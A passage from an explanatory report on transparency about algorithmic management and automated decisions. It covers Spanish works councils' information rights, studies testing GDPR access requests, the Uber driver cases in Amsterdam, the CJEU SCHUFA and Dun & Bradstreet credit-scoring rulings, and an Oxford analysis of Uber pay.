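Even a complete count of requests would not measure compliance, because the law does not say that worker representatives must ask first. *Derecho de información algorítmica de los representantes de los trabajadores* (2024) quotes the law, which gives the works council a right to "be informed by the company" at appropriate intervals. CCOO, one of Spain's two largest unions, argues in a legal note that companies must provide the information without waiting to be asked. On this reading, a company that uses a covered system without informing the council is breaking the law even if nobody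 has complained.

Vieira describes the duty as a right for unions to see an algorithm's source code on request, but the law refers only to "parameters, rules and instructions", which a company could explain in ordinary language without handing over any code. Unions that expect to receive thousands of lines of code have more reason to feel unqualified to ask.

In 2022, Spain's labour ministry published a guide that brought together companies' duties to inform employees and their representatives about algorithms. Vieira concluded that the guide had not yet had any practical effect.

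### What the collective agreements say about algorithms

Unions can also use collective agreements to obtain more than the law requires. Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues examined the agreements that cover delivery and ride-hailing workers in Spain, and interviewed unions, employers' groups and workers. The European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research and CCOO's research foundation published the study. CCOO had a stake in the findings because it helped to negotiate some of the agreements, but the study still reports that unions had achieved little on algorithms.

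The strongest clause they found is in an agreement Just Eat signed in December 2021 with CCOO and UGT, Spain's other large union. Article 68 requires the company to explain what information its software uses to organise work, such as contracted hours and couriers' preferred schedules. People must oversee the software's decisions, and the software may not use data, such as gender or nationality, that could lead to violations of fundamental rights. Just Eat may not use couriers' conversations with a chatbot to punish them.

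The agreement also created a committee, with two members from the company and two from the unions, to handle information about the algorithms. It did not start work during the period studied. Union representatives told Vieira that Just Eat had taken no steps to set it up, but admitted that they had not pressed the matter. In January 2025 the parties extended the agreement for a year and asked a new negotiating body to get the committee started.

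The agreement also set a basic wage of €8.50 an hour, rest periods and extra pay for night work. The unions had more success negotiating these familiar terms than using their new right to information.

Ride-hailing agreements do not mention algorithms or data collection. Drivers for Uber and Cabify usually work for intermediary companies, which negotiate with the unions. The 2025 agreement for Andalusia, for example, makes it a minor disciplinary offence to reject three trips in a month without good reason and a very serious one to reject seven, but does not require anyone to explain how the app decides which trips to offer.

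In a framework agreement signed in May 2023, national union and employer organisations called on companies and industries to negotiate rules for AI and for transparency about algorithms. Several collective agreements now provide for algorithm committees, but progress has been slow. Negotiators told Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues that they gave priority to pay and working time and lacked training, and both sides were waiting for Spain to implement the EU's Platform Work Directive.

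### What workers knew about their data

In the same research, couriers and drivers used their individual rights under the GDPR to request their data from four companies. They made 32 requests and received ten replies. Many workers who were interested at first never made a request. Some had not known they had the right or how to use it, and others feared the company would dismiss them or block them from the app.

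The researchers had expected some of this fear, so they tried to recruit works council members and union delegates, who have more protection against dismissal. They concluded that a collective request through worker representatives would be the best way to get this information. A request from a works council does not identify any one courier as a troublemaker.

Workers generally knew that companies collected data about them and used algorithms to manage them, but did not know how the data affected their shifts or evaluations. Except for those who were representatives, they also seemed unaware of what unions were doing about it. The unions wanted to negotiate over algorithms but showed little concern about the collection of workers' data.

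One courier's records show what a union could do with such data. Just Eat supplied shift times from November 2022 to July 2024, and the researchers compared them with the collective agreement. The scheduled shifts complied with the limits on working hours and the minimum of 12 hours' rest between workdays. But the actual login and logout times showed that some of these breaks had lasted only about ten hours. Data from one person, obtained under the GDPR, can't show how common short breaks were, but a works council could find out if it had the same records for every courier.

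### The ruling against Foundever

The duty to inform worker representatives reached the National Court in a case outside the courier sector. *El principio de transparencia algorítmica en el Derecho público español* (Bonnet Parejo, 2025) identifies the company as Foundever Spain, which provides telephone and online customer service. It used an algorithm to plan employees' shifts and breaks but had not told their representatives how it worked. On July 4, 2025, the court ruled that this violated the constitutional right to union freedom and, according to Bonnet Parejo, ordered the company to provide enough information about the system's parameters.

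The court also awarded the union CGT €6,500 in compensation, the full amount it had requested. *Algoritmos e inteligencia artificial frente a libertad sindical* (López Cumbre, 2025) quotes this part of the ruling. The judges took into account the size of the workforce and found that the company had, in a sense, been untruthful to avoid giving any information. They based the amount on the scale of fines for failing to inform worker representatives.

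A payment of €6,500 is small for a company large enough to need scheduling software. The order to explain the system matters more because it gives the union information it can use in negotiations. Neither account reports what Foundever then disclosed or whether its employees' schedules improved.

The ruling also shows how a union can challenge a company's claim that the duty does not apply. López Cumbre notes that companies often say they are following their usual procedure with newer technology. Because union freedom is a fundamental right, the union must first present only evidence that points to a violation, and the company must then justify its conduct. If the union says it never received the information, the company must prove that it provided it.

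A union still needs some evidence that software is making decisions. But its members see their own schedules, hear managers describe the system and can compare experiences. They therefore have a better chance of showing that the duty applies than a job seeker in New York, who cannot see how much weight an employer gives to a score.

### The case for a collective right

The main arguments for giving the information to a works council are that it can bargain with the company and that it remains when couriers leave. A courier who learns that lateness lowers her score can only try to arrive earlier, while a works council can ask the company to ignore delays that restaurants cause. Vieira estimated that more than half of Just Eat's couriers in large cities left each year.

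There is less evidence that works councils have the necessary expertise. The unions in Vieira's study gave their lack of expertise as a reason for not using the right. Nieto Rojas (2025), in *Algoritmos, plataformas digitales y negociación colectiva*, also warns that algorithms challenge unions' ability to represent workers effectively. But a national union can train one specialist to advise many works councils, whereas an individual courier would have to start from nothing. CCOO publishes a guide to AI for its representatives and added legal advice on algorithmic transparency in 2026. Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues report that representatives need only enough knowledge to recognise an algorithmic system and its possible biases.

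Small companies are a harder problem to solve. Spanish law provides for works councils in workplaces with at least 50 employees and for elected staff delegates in smaller ones, but workplaces with fewer than six employees have neither. López Cumbre points out that staff delegates and some union delegates also have the right to information, so it is not limited to works councils. It still doesn't help employees who have not elected anyone, and their main alternative remains the GDPR's individual right of access.

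Companies also object that an explanation could reveal trade secrets. Bonnet Parejo reports that the National Court did not accept this argument in the Foundever case, but recognised that a company may sometimes have a legitimate reason to limit access. The company could then let representatives read documents under supervision or have an independent expert examine the system. Her summary of the ruling calls for some caution because she names CCOO as the claimant, whereas the passage quoted by López Cumbre names CGT. But limiting access in these ways is sensible, and Spanish law already requires worker representatives to keep confidential information secret.

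In September 2025 the Supreme Court took a similar view of secrecy when it ruled that Civio, a transparency group, could have access to the source code of a government program that decides who receives a discount on electricity bills. The case concerned the public's right to government information, so it does not settle what a private employer must disclose. But the ruling makes it harder for an employer to argue that software is automatically secret.

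López Cumbre, who advises a law firm, objects more broadly that algorithms are tools for organising work and that employers should be free to choose their tools. She accepts that other fundamental rights limit this freedom, but wants to leave companies room to use it. The information duty leaves them considerable room, because a company must explain its system but does not need the works council's approval.

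That freedom also prompts the opposite objection, that the right is too weak. A works council that learns of an unfair rule can bargain over it but cannot order the company to change it. Unions have already used mediation and lawsuits to prevent or reduce penalties for couriers and drivers with poor performance figures. Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues do not report that any of those cases relied on information obtained under Article 64.4(d).

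## Tests of how organisations answer GDPR access requests

Most organisations reply when researchers ask for personal data under the GDPR, but the replies are often late or incomplete, and few explain how the organisation makes automated decisions. *Let My Data Go* (2026), a study of data brokers, cites response rates between 55% and 93% in studies of popular websites and businesses. The Spanish couriers and drivers received only ten replies to 32 requests, a rate of about 31%.

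### How the tests work

Researchers often use a service for a while before sending a request, so that it has some data to return. They record what the reply contains and when it arrives, and may also record how many reminders they had to send and whether an ordinary person could understand the reply. *Data subject rights as a research methodology*, a systematic review, found 32 studies that had used data subject rights to collect data, most of them to measure compliance with the law.

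Completeness is the hardest part to judge, because the requester doesn't know what the organisation holds. One solution is to keep a separate record. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) compared the researchers' own log of activity on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube with the files the platforms supplied.

Another solution is to compare replies and ask again. *Collectively exercising the right of access* (Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten, 2018) describes how Amsterdam's Schiphol airport gave four people the same answer, that it held no data about them, although one had asked about a particular flight and another about the tracking of phones through Wi-Fi. After a follow-up letter, the airport said that it did keep luggage and boarding pass data, but deleted them a few days after each flight. The Dutch employee insurance agency also told a participant that it used none of her data.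 When she pointed out that, according to its website, it recorded the income of every employee in the country, it sent her many pages of records.

Two of the main studies tested similar rights under the national laws that preceded the GDPR. For *Collectively exercising the right of access*, two of the researchers and five volunteers sent 106 requests, mostly to Dutch public bodies and companies. Almost all of the requests fell under the older Dutch law. For *Shattering one-way mirrors* (2018), Ausloos and Dewitte had three law students write to 66 online services in the first half of 2017.

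Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann also covered both periods in *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020). They posed as an ordinary German user and wrote to the vendors of 225 mobile apps in 2015, 2018 and 2019. Urban, Tatang and colleagues tested responses only under the new law in *A Study on Subject Data Access in Online Advertising after the GDPR* (2019). They wrote to 38 companies that had tracked them online, in June 2018 and again that September.

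| Study | Requests sent | Organisations that replied | Quality of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ausloos and Dewitte | 2017 | 74% | 67% of replies were insufficient |
| Mahieu and colleagues | Almost all before the GDPR | About 80% | 22% answered every part of the request |
| Kröger and colleagues | 2015, 2018 and 2019 | 74–81%, depending on the year | Vendors fulfilled 15–53% of requests, depending on the year |
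| Urban and colleagues | June and September 2018 | 55% disclosed information in time | 34% sent a copy of the data in time |

The measure in the last column varies between studies, so it cannot be used to rank them. But in every study, many more organisations replied than replied adequately. In *The Unwanted Sharing Economy* (2018), an earlier version of the advertising study, 32 of 36 companies replied within the legal period, but only 21 had finished dealing with the request by then.

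The reply rates probably also overstate how well the organisations would answer a customer who wrote only once. The law students sent reminders at least once a month for five months, and had to take extra steps in 87% of cases to get any reaction. None of the services gave a complete answer at the first attempt.

*GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020) describes the largest of these tests, which covered 341 organisations around the world, most of them leading websites in their category. The researchers could not obtain the data from 36% of the sites. Those that dealt with the request took 16 days on average, well within the one-month limit, but many sent files that were hard to interpret, with no guide.

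### Why some organisations did not answer

Some organisations ignored requests that they could have answered. Help Net Security's *The state of GDPR compliance in the mobile app space* reports that the researchers in the app study wrote again to silent vendors under another false identity, offering to promote their apps on a blog or YouTube channel. After the first round, 31% of the silent vendors replied, and after the third 22% did, many within hours. The rest may have lacked the staff to read their email or had no interest in publicity.

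Other organisations did not understand the request. When one of the Dutch participants wrote to the cable company Ziggo, a customer service agent phoned to ask whether she had a problem with her password. A complaints manager then referred her to the privacy policy, which said she had a right to her data. Ziggo had still not sent her any data nine months later.

Several services in the 2017 test mistook a request for data for a request to delete it, and some deleted the student's account. One platform that did so explained that "real users never ask for this type of information" and said it received such questions once or twice a year.

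The problem persists in more recent tests. *RADS-Checker* (2024) examined apps in several Android markets and found that the main reason researchers' emailed requests for data failed was that nobody replied. In one market, about 31% of the apps did not mention the right of access in their privacy policies.

### Whether organisations explain their decisions

Researchers have tested Article 15(1)(h), the duty to explain the logic of automated decisions, most thoroughly on home insurers, which use personal data to set each customer's price.

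In *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance*, Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020) had customers of seven Swedish insurers ask how the companies set their premiums. The seven held 90–95% of the Swedish home insurance market. Researchers later repeated the test in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Poland, which brought the total to 26 insurers. Volunteers wrote to their own insurers between December 2018 and May 2021, citing the relevant GDPR article without mentioning the study.

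All but two of the insurers replied, a better rate than in most general tests. They usually named some of the factors behind the price, such as the customer's address, age or family status, but far fewer explained how those factors affected it. One Danish insurer said it charged less in neighbourhoods with few burglaries, and two others told customers the exact discounts they had received. Only one of the four Dutch insurers listed the types of data it used, and the others cited business confidentiality.

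A list of factors is of limited use. A customer who learns that her age, address and past claims affect her premium cannot tell which of them made it high, or how much she would save after a year without a claim. She also cannot judge whether the insurer treats people in her neighbourhood unfairly.

Several insurers gave reasons why the disclosure duty in Article 15(1)(h) might not apply to them, so the test does not show how many broke the law. One Finnish insurer replied that a price is an offer, not a decision. Another said that an employee made the final decision, and a Polish insurer said that its software played only a supporting role. These statements may be true, and if the duty covers only fully automated decisions with serious effects, some insurers disclosed more than they had to. The article's wording also differs slightly between languages, which makes it harder to say exactly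 when the duty applies. Courts have since ruled on parts of this question, but at the time each insurer had much the same freedom as employers in New York to decide whether the law applied to it.

Companies in other industries explained even less. In a test of 15 companies that sell to consumers, none explained its algorithms or automated decisions. The advertising companies received four questions, including whether they used the data for profiling. In the first round, 21 answered the question about what data they held, but only nine answered the one about profiling, and six did in the second round. Urban and colleagues also found that only eight of the 39 privacy policies they read stated whether the company did profiling.

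*The right of access in automated decision-making* (Custers and Heijne, 2022) surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 European countries, 21 of which replied, and interviewed experts from seven privacy organisations. Most respondents thought companies should disclose many kinds of information about the logic and consequences of automated decisions, but said companies rarely or never did so. Companies often cited trade secrets to refuse a request or limit their answer, although the GDPR's preamble says trade secrets should not be a reason to withhold everything. Authorities and privacy organisations mostly hear from dissatisfied people, so their impression could be too negative, but it fits what happened when ordinary customers made requests.

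An organisation that returns someone's data therefore often leaves out the logic. However, there is much less evidence on this than on basic requests, and the most detailed part concerns a single type of insurance. The researchers also recruited many of the volunteers from their own colleagues and acquaintances, who may write clearer requests than most customers would.

### What the regulators' review found

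Regulators have also reviewed compliance with the right of access, mostly by asking organisations about their own practices. In 2024, 30 authorities took part in a joint review organised by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which they coordinate their work. They contacted 13,893 organisations, and the EDPB's *2024 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2025) reports that 1,185 (about 9%) answered the questionnaire. About half of the respondents were public bodies.

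Eleven authorities rated the respondents' compliance as high, one as very high and seven as average. Another ten said the answers were too varied or too few for an overall rating. These ratings seem better than the results of the tests, in which a third or more of organisations often failed to provide what the researchers had asked for.

The low response rate could explain much of the difference. Where answering was voluntary, an organisation with no procedure for access requests had good reason to ignore a long questionnaire from its regulator. If 90% of the organisations that answered complied with the law and only half of the others did, the overall rate would be about 53%. The authorities that opened formal investigations avoided this problem because every organisation they contacted replied.

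The questionnaire also measured something different, since an organisation can truthfully report that it has a procedure and trained staff yet still send an incomplete file. Only some authorities asked for internal documents to check the answers, and a few let organisations answer anonymously. The results also depend on which organisations were chosen. Researchers have often tested app vendors and advertising companies, while the review included many public bodies and companies in regulated industries such as banking, which a few authorities thought did better than others.

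Despite the favourable ratings, the authorities found many of the same faults as the researchers. Some organisations searched only their main databases or left out internal messages about the person. Others sent their general privacy policy instead of information about the person's case, or asked the person to narrow the request without checking whether they held much data about them. Some refused requests because of the cost. The review is therefore better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does. The authorities could measure how often by sending test requests to a random sample of the organisations they contacted, including those that did not answer.

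### Data sent to the wrong person

The right of access can harm people if an organisation sends their data to an impostor. About three quarters of the app vendors did not check who was asking, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Computer Scientists on Undercover Mission* (2020), and one sent the researchers sensitive data about someone else. In the test of 341 organisations, almost half of those that handled the request had flaws that could expose users' data. Urban and colleagues cite two further studies in which researchers impersonated other people and got companies to hand over those people's data.

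Some vendors that skipped an identity check might not have given the data to an impostor. A vendor that replies only to the email address on the account has some protection without asking for a passport. But if one email is enough to obtain someone's address, messages or purchase records, an impostor can easily steal them, and the victim may never find out.

Some organisations make the opposite mistake and demand too much proof. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, found that the institutions sometimes processed excessive personal data when checking identities. Several advertising companies asked for a copy of an identity card. If a company knows a person only by the number of a cookie in her browser, the card gives it her name but does not show that the cookie is hers. *Let My Data Go* reports another test, in which researchers asked companies for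 the data linked to their internet addresses and offered no other identification. Every company refused because it could not verify who they were.

For services with user accounts, the best solution is to let people log in and download their own data. Logging in confirms who they are, and no employee has to handle the request. Kröger and colleagues concluded that the process would stay unsatisfactory as long as vendors accepted requests by email and answered them by hand. The EDPB lists self-service downloads among the good practices it found. But the company decides what the download includes, and in the 2017 test, the few replies that came through such tools were incomplete in many ways. A download may also leave out inferences about the person and the logic of decisions, so a company that offers one should still answer further questions.

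### Cost and misuse

Organisations also object that requests take too much time. The EDPB acknowledges that answering them properly can be slow and expensive, but the GDPR has no general exception for requests that take a lot of work. An organisation can refuse a request or charge a fee only if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", a phrase that regulators interpret narrowly.

Coordinated requests can burden organisations. Some Dutch organisations told Mahieu and colleagues that earlier campaigns had felt almost like a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by flooding it with traffic. The researchers still considered their own test justified because organisations have a legal duty to answer, but they recommended that larger studies spread requests across more organisations.

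Most organisations receive few requests, however. In the regulators' review, about 74% of respondents reported ten or fewer in 2023, including some that held data on many people. The EDPB suspects that the true number was higher, because some organisations do not recognise requests or have no central record of them. But the Dutch researchers also found organisations that said they had never received a request before, including Stedin, an energy network company with about two million customers. The total work is therefore probably small for most organisations, even if each request takes hours.

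The low number of requests also helps to explain the poor replies. A company that gets three requests a year has little reason to build a system for answering them, while one that gets thousands can automate the work. The authorities found that organisations with more requests tended to comply better. If people used the right more often, compliance might improve and each reply might cost less, although large companies also start with more staff and money.

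Some organisations refuse requests because they suspect that the person wants the data for a purpose other than checking how it is used, such as a dispute with an employer. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that people need not give a reason for a request, and that an organisation cannot refuse one merely because the person has another motive. Worry about misuse has nevertheless encouraged proposals to narrow the right of access. A person in a dispute may have a particularly good reason to check an organisation's records, so using the right in this way is not in itself an abuse.

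The tests led to at least one small change. After corresponding with the students, a large Belgian supermarket chain updated its privacy policy to mention the right of access. Some of the Dutch volunteers also believed that their requests had pushed organisations to set up a process for handling them. Neither change shows that an organisation began to use people's data more fairly.

### Whether compliance has improved

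The app study is the best evidence of change over time. Vendors gave acceptable responses to 53% of requests in 2018 and 41% in 2019, so the lowest figure in the study's published range, 15%, must come from 2015. That first round is hard to compare with the others because its request was informal, while the later two cited the law and warned that the researchers would report vendors that did not reply.

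Wording could account for much of that increase. In *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure* (2016), a test from before the GDPR, only 22% of app vendors satisfactorily answered the first request. The figure rose to 43% after a second, more formal request. The law had not changed between the two requests, so firmer wording, or just asking twice, had roughly doubled the success rate.

The decline between 2018 and 2019 is more informative because both requests were formal. With about 200 vendors in each round, chance would rarely produce a fall of 12 percentage points. Companies may have prepared for the GDPR's arrival in May 2018 and then paid less attention to it. However, 9% of the apps closed and 27% of the researchers' accounts disappeared during the study, which may have made it harder for vendors to find any data. The data that vendors did send became easier to understand.

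The two rounds of the advertising study also suggest a decline, from 14 companies that gave access in June 2018 to eight in September. But with so few companies, the difference could easily be due to chance. More companies said in September that they held no data, which may have been true.

Later studies still found problems. *Needle in the Haystack* (Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel, 2023) found that, five years after the GDPR took effect, some websites still compiled the data by hand, which made people wait longer. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) compared the files that major online services supplied in November 2018 and November 2023. The quality varied, and no service met all the requirements. Even large companies with years of practice fell short, though a service could improve a great deal and still not meet every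 requirement.

Comparing different studies by date does not reliably show a trend, because they tested different organisations. In two tests in California, which has its own right of access, about 19% of Android app developers did not respond to requests, compared with over 40% of registered data brokers. The law was the same, so the type of company probably accounts for much of the difference. The insurance test cannot show a trend either, since the Swedish requests came first and the later ones went to insurers in other countries.

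In a better test, researchers would send the same request to the same organisations every few years, from accounts of similar age, and score the replies the same way. This would show whether the organisations had improved, but some might have improved only because an earlier test had alerted them to the law. Researchers could check for this by including organisations in each round that they had never contacted before. If the new organisations did as well as the others, the testing probably did not cause the improvement. To show that the GDPR caused it, researchers would also need to compare these organisations with similar ones that the law does not cover.

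## Access requests used in court and in research

People backed by lawyers, unions or researchers have obtained much more through the GDPR's right of access than people usually get alone. Ride-hailing drivers won a ruling that Uber must explain automated decisions about them, and Oxford researchers used data from 258 drivers to measure how much of each fare the company kept. These results took years, and the companies seldom changed how they treated people. The clearest exception is the German credit agency SCHUFA, which introduced a simpler score in March 2026.

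### The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

A group of mostly British drivers sued Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, in Amsterdam because both companies had Dutch subsidiaries. The drivers had support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit run by former Uber driver James Farrar.

Some of the drivers wanted a fuller copy of their data and an explanation of how the apps managed their work. Uber had sent them a few digital files, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, but they thought these revealed too little. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the drivers suing Ola asked for their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and information about how the app allocated trips. Other drivers had lost their Uber accounts after the company accused them of fraud and wanted to know why.

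The first rulings, in March 2021, gave the drivers little. The Amsterdam District Court rejected the claim that software had dismissed the Uber drivers, though it ordered Ola to explain automated deductions from pay. In the Uber access case, the court considered eight types of data separately. According to a summary by ComplyCloud, the court refused access to "tags", Uber's descriptions of drivers' behaviour, because a driver could not verify them. It treated passengers' feedback as the driver's personal data, but Uber had to make the feedback anonymous before disclosing it.

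The court also turned down some requests because the drivers had not specified which data they wanted. *Uber 'Robo-Firing' Case Dismissed, Ola Faces Algorithmic Deduction Inquiry* quotes Jill Toh, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, who objected that the drivers needed access because they did not know what the companies recorded. She welcomed, though, the court's rejection of Uber's argument that the drivers were abusing the GDPR.

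In a separate case that April, the court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers it had dismissed, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The ruling required Uber to change its conduct as well as its disclosures. But the court ruled by default, without hearing a defence from Uber, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a contested case would have ended.

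The drivers did much better on appeal. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that several of the companies' practices met the legal test for automated decisions. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* lists them as assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring them for fraud and deactivating their accounts. Uber had said its staff reviewed the deactivations, but the court considered this review "nothing more than a symbolic act", according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

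Uber therefore had to tell the drivers which factors it had used and the general weight of each, so that they could understand and challenge the decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also held that companies could not use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain an algorithmic decision.

Six months later, two of the deactivated drivers still had no such explanation. Uber had told them more about the human review but nothing about the automated part of the decision. On October 5, 2023, the District Court ruled that Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. The court refused to cap the total, and the judge suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing how its business worked. The available accounts were written within days of the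 ruling, so they don't show whether the growing penalty led Uber to explain the decision.

A third driver received an explanation that the court accepted. According to *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023), a TechCrunch report, Uber told him that an automated rule had compared the number of rides he completed with the number of cancelled rides for which he collected a fee. The rule flagged him for possible fraud because he had collected an unusually high number of cancellation fees in a short time.

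Uber did not have to tell the driver how many cancellations would trigger the flag. It argued that drivers who knew the limit could commit fraud just below it, and the judge agreed. The driver could still use the explanation to check his cancellations and look for an innocent reason for them, but he could not tell whether he was just over the limit or far beyond it.

The ruling did not decide whether any of the three drivers had committed fraud, and it did not restore their accounts. Uber maintained that trained staff had reviewed the flags, as they normally do. The third driver gained information he could use in a later dispute, but the case did not show that Uber had changed how it detected fraud or dismissed drivers.

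### When a credit score counts as a decision

Uber both calculated the fraud flags and closed the accounts. In consumer lending, one company often calculates a score and another uses it to decide whether to lend, which can leave a rejected borrower with nobody to ask.

In July 2018, a woman in Germany applied to TeamBank for a loan of €5,000. SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency, gave the bank a score of 85.96% for her. The bank considered this a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method in broad terms but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its business customers made the actual decisions.

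If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it would not have counted as making a decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) prevented this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

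The same reasoning might apply to a vendor whose software scores job applicants, if employers rarely interview anyone with a low score. The vendor could then owe applicants an explanation even though the employer makes the final choice.

But the ruling leaves room for argument about how strongly a lender relied on a score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU accepted the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. It did not rule that this was true of every lender or every loan.

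German courts have since disagreed about what a borrower must prove, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. In April 2025 a regional court in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's score had been decisive unless the agency could show otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000. Higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg dismissed similar claims because the claimants had not shown that the score determined the decision in their case. Borrowers have difficulty showing this because the bank holds most of the evidence. SCHUFA said it would appeal the Bayreuth ruling and others like it.

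### What an explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU set out what companies must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too great a risk. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good. Its only explanation was that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

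The Vienna court handling her case asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert recommended that it provide her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also recommended that it list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

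The CJEU ruled that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in plain language, even if its system is complicated, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could say that an applicant would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could then correct a wrong date or argue that the rule was unreasonable. But she could not tell whether the system disadvantaged people of a particular sex or nationality, since that would require other people's results.

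The ruling also requires a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that Austria could not make it a general rule to deny access that would compromise a trade secret, because the interests have to be weighed in each case.

This case shows that a favourable ruling may achieve little at first. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained its decision adequately, and that judgment became final. The woman asked Vienna's city authorities to enforce it, but they decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, even though it had given her nothing more. She had to sue again, and the CJEU's ruling came more than five years after the original judgment.

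### Whether SCHUFA's explanations changed

German and Austrian courts soon demanded more detail. The Bayreuth judgment, published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), required SCHUFA to explain how its input data affected the score and with what weight. In August 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that another credit agency, KSV1870, must explain the scoring procedure it had actually used.

The woman TeamBank had rejected won her case in the Wiesbaden administrative court in November 2025, more than seven years after she first asked SCHUFA for an explanation. PPC Land reports that the court required SCHUFA to rank the factors behind her score by influence and explain how changes in her data would have altered it. SCHUFA could keep its formula secret. The court ordered the state's data protection authority to act but let it decide how, and allowed an appeal.

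By then SCHUFA had announced a new score that consumers could calculate themselves, which made it harder to argue that a detailed explanation would damage its business. It introduced the score, which uses 12 factors instead of about 250, on March 17, 2026, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Consumers can now see their data and score for free through an online account.

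Each factor adds a published number of points to a total of up to 999. Someone with no recorded payment problems receives 264 points for that factor. Someone who has just settled a debt after a payment problem receives 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. A consumer can therefore work out that a newly settled debt lowers her score by 164 points, and that the reduction shrinks to 112 points after two years. This is close to the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested.

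SCHUFA also now counts all credit enquiries within 28 days as one, so a consumer who compares several loan offers does not lose points for each. Consumers and businesses now see the same score. Previously, SCHUFA gave consumers a general score that lenders did not use, and gave lenders industry-specific scores.

The court cases probably contributed to these changes but may not have been the only cause. SCHUFA describes its new transparency as voluntary, while Huertas reports that commentators think the CJEU's rulings made it unavoidable. Business customers could test the new score from April 2025, two months after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, so SCHUFA had almost certainly started work on it before that ruling. The 2023 ruling against SCHUFA's own practice is therefore a more likely influence.

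Many consumers may not benefit from SCHUFA's new score yet. By March 2026, only about a quarter of the companies that had used its industry scores had switched to the new one, and the old scores will remain available until the end of 2028. A borrower could therefore study her new score in the app and still be refused by a bank that uses an old one.

It is also unclear whether consumers fared better overall. SCHUFA expects 9% of them to move to a higher score class, which may make credit easier to get, and 8% to move to a lower one, which could make it harder. It expects the other 83% to stay in the same class, so most consumers gain a better understanding of their score but lenders classify them as before.

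### What 258 drivers' data revealed about Uber's pay

Researchers can also combine the results of many access requests to study a system as a whole. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a study by Oxford researchers, analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. Worker Info Exchange requested the data from Uber on the drivers' behalf, using the right of access that the UK kept after leaving the EU.

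The researchers studied what happened after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which began in London in February 2023. Before then, a fare depended on the trip's time and distance, and Uber took a fixed share, most recently 25%. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay can vary independently. The app does not show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask, so they cannot work out Uber's share of a fare.

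Uber typically supplied 40 to 45 files per driver, and the researchers had to clean and combine them. The files had no common trip number, so the researchers matched fares to payments by time and asked drivers what the fields meant. They also held a session with 15 drivers to choose what to measure. Some drivers were concerned that they were spending more time waiting for jobs, for example, so the researchers measured waiting time. They found that in most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

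| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After dynamic pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue after drivers' pay, per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation. They do not deduct drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. The revenue figures compare January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024, because Uber's files lacked usable fares for the year between. The study does not mention adjusting these figures for inflation, which was high over this period, so the real increase was probably smaller than the 38% it reports.

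Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the figures and that some claims were "totally false". It said its average weekly share had been stable for several years and that drivers saw what they would earn before accepting a trip (BBC, *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*).

The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (2025) and the BBC both reported that Uber's commission had risen from about 25% to 29%. These figures are medians. The mean stayed at 25%, so the findings do not contradict Uber's claim about its average share.

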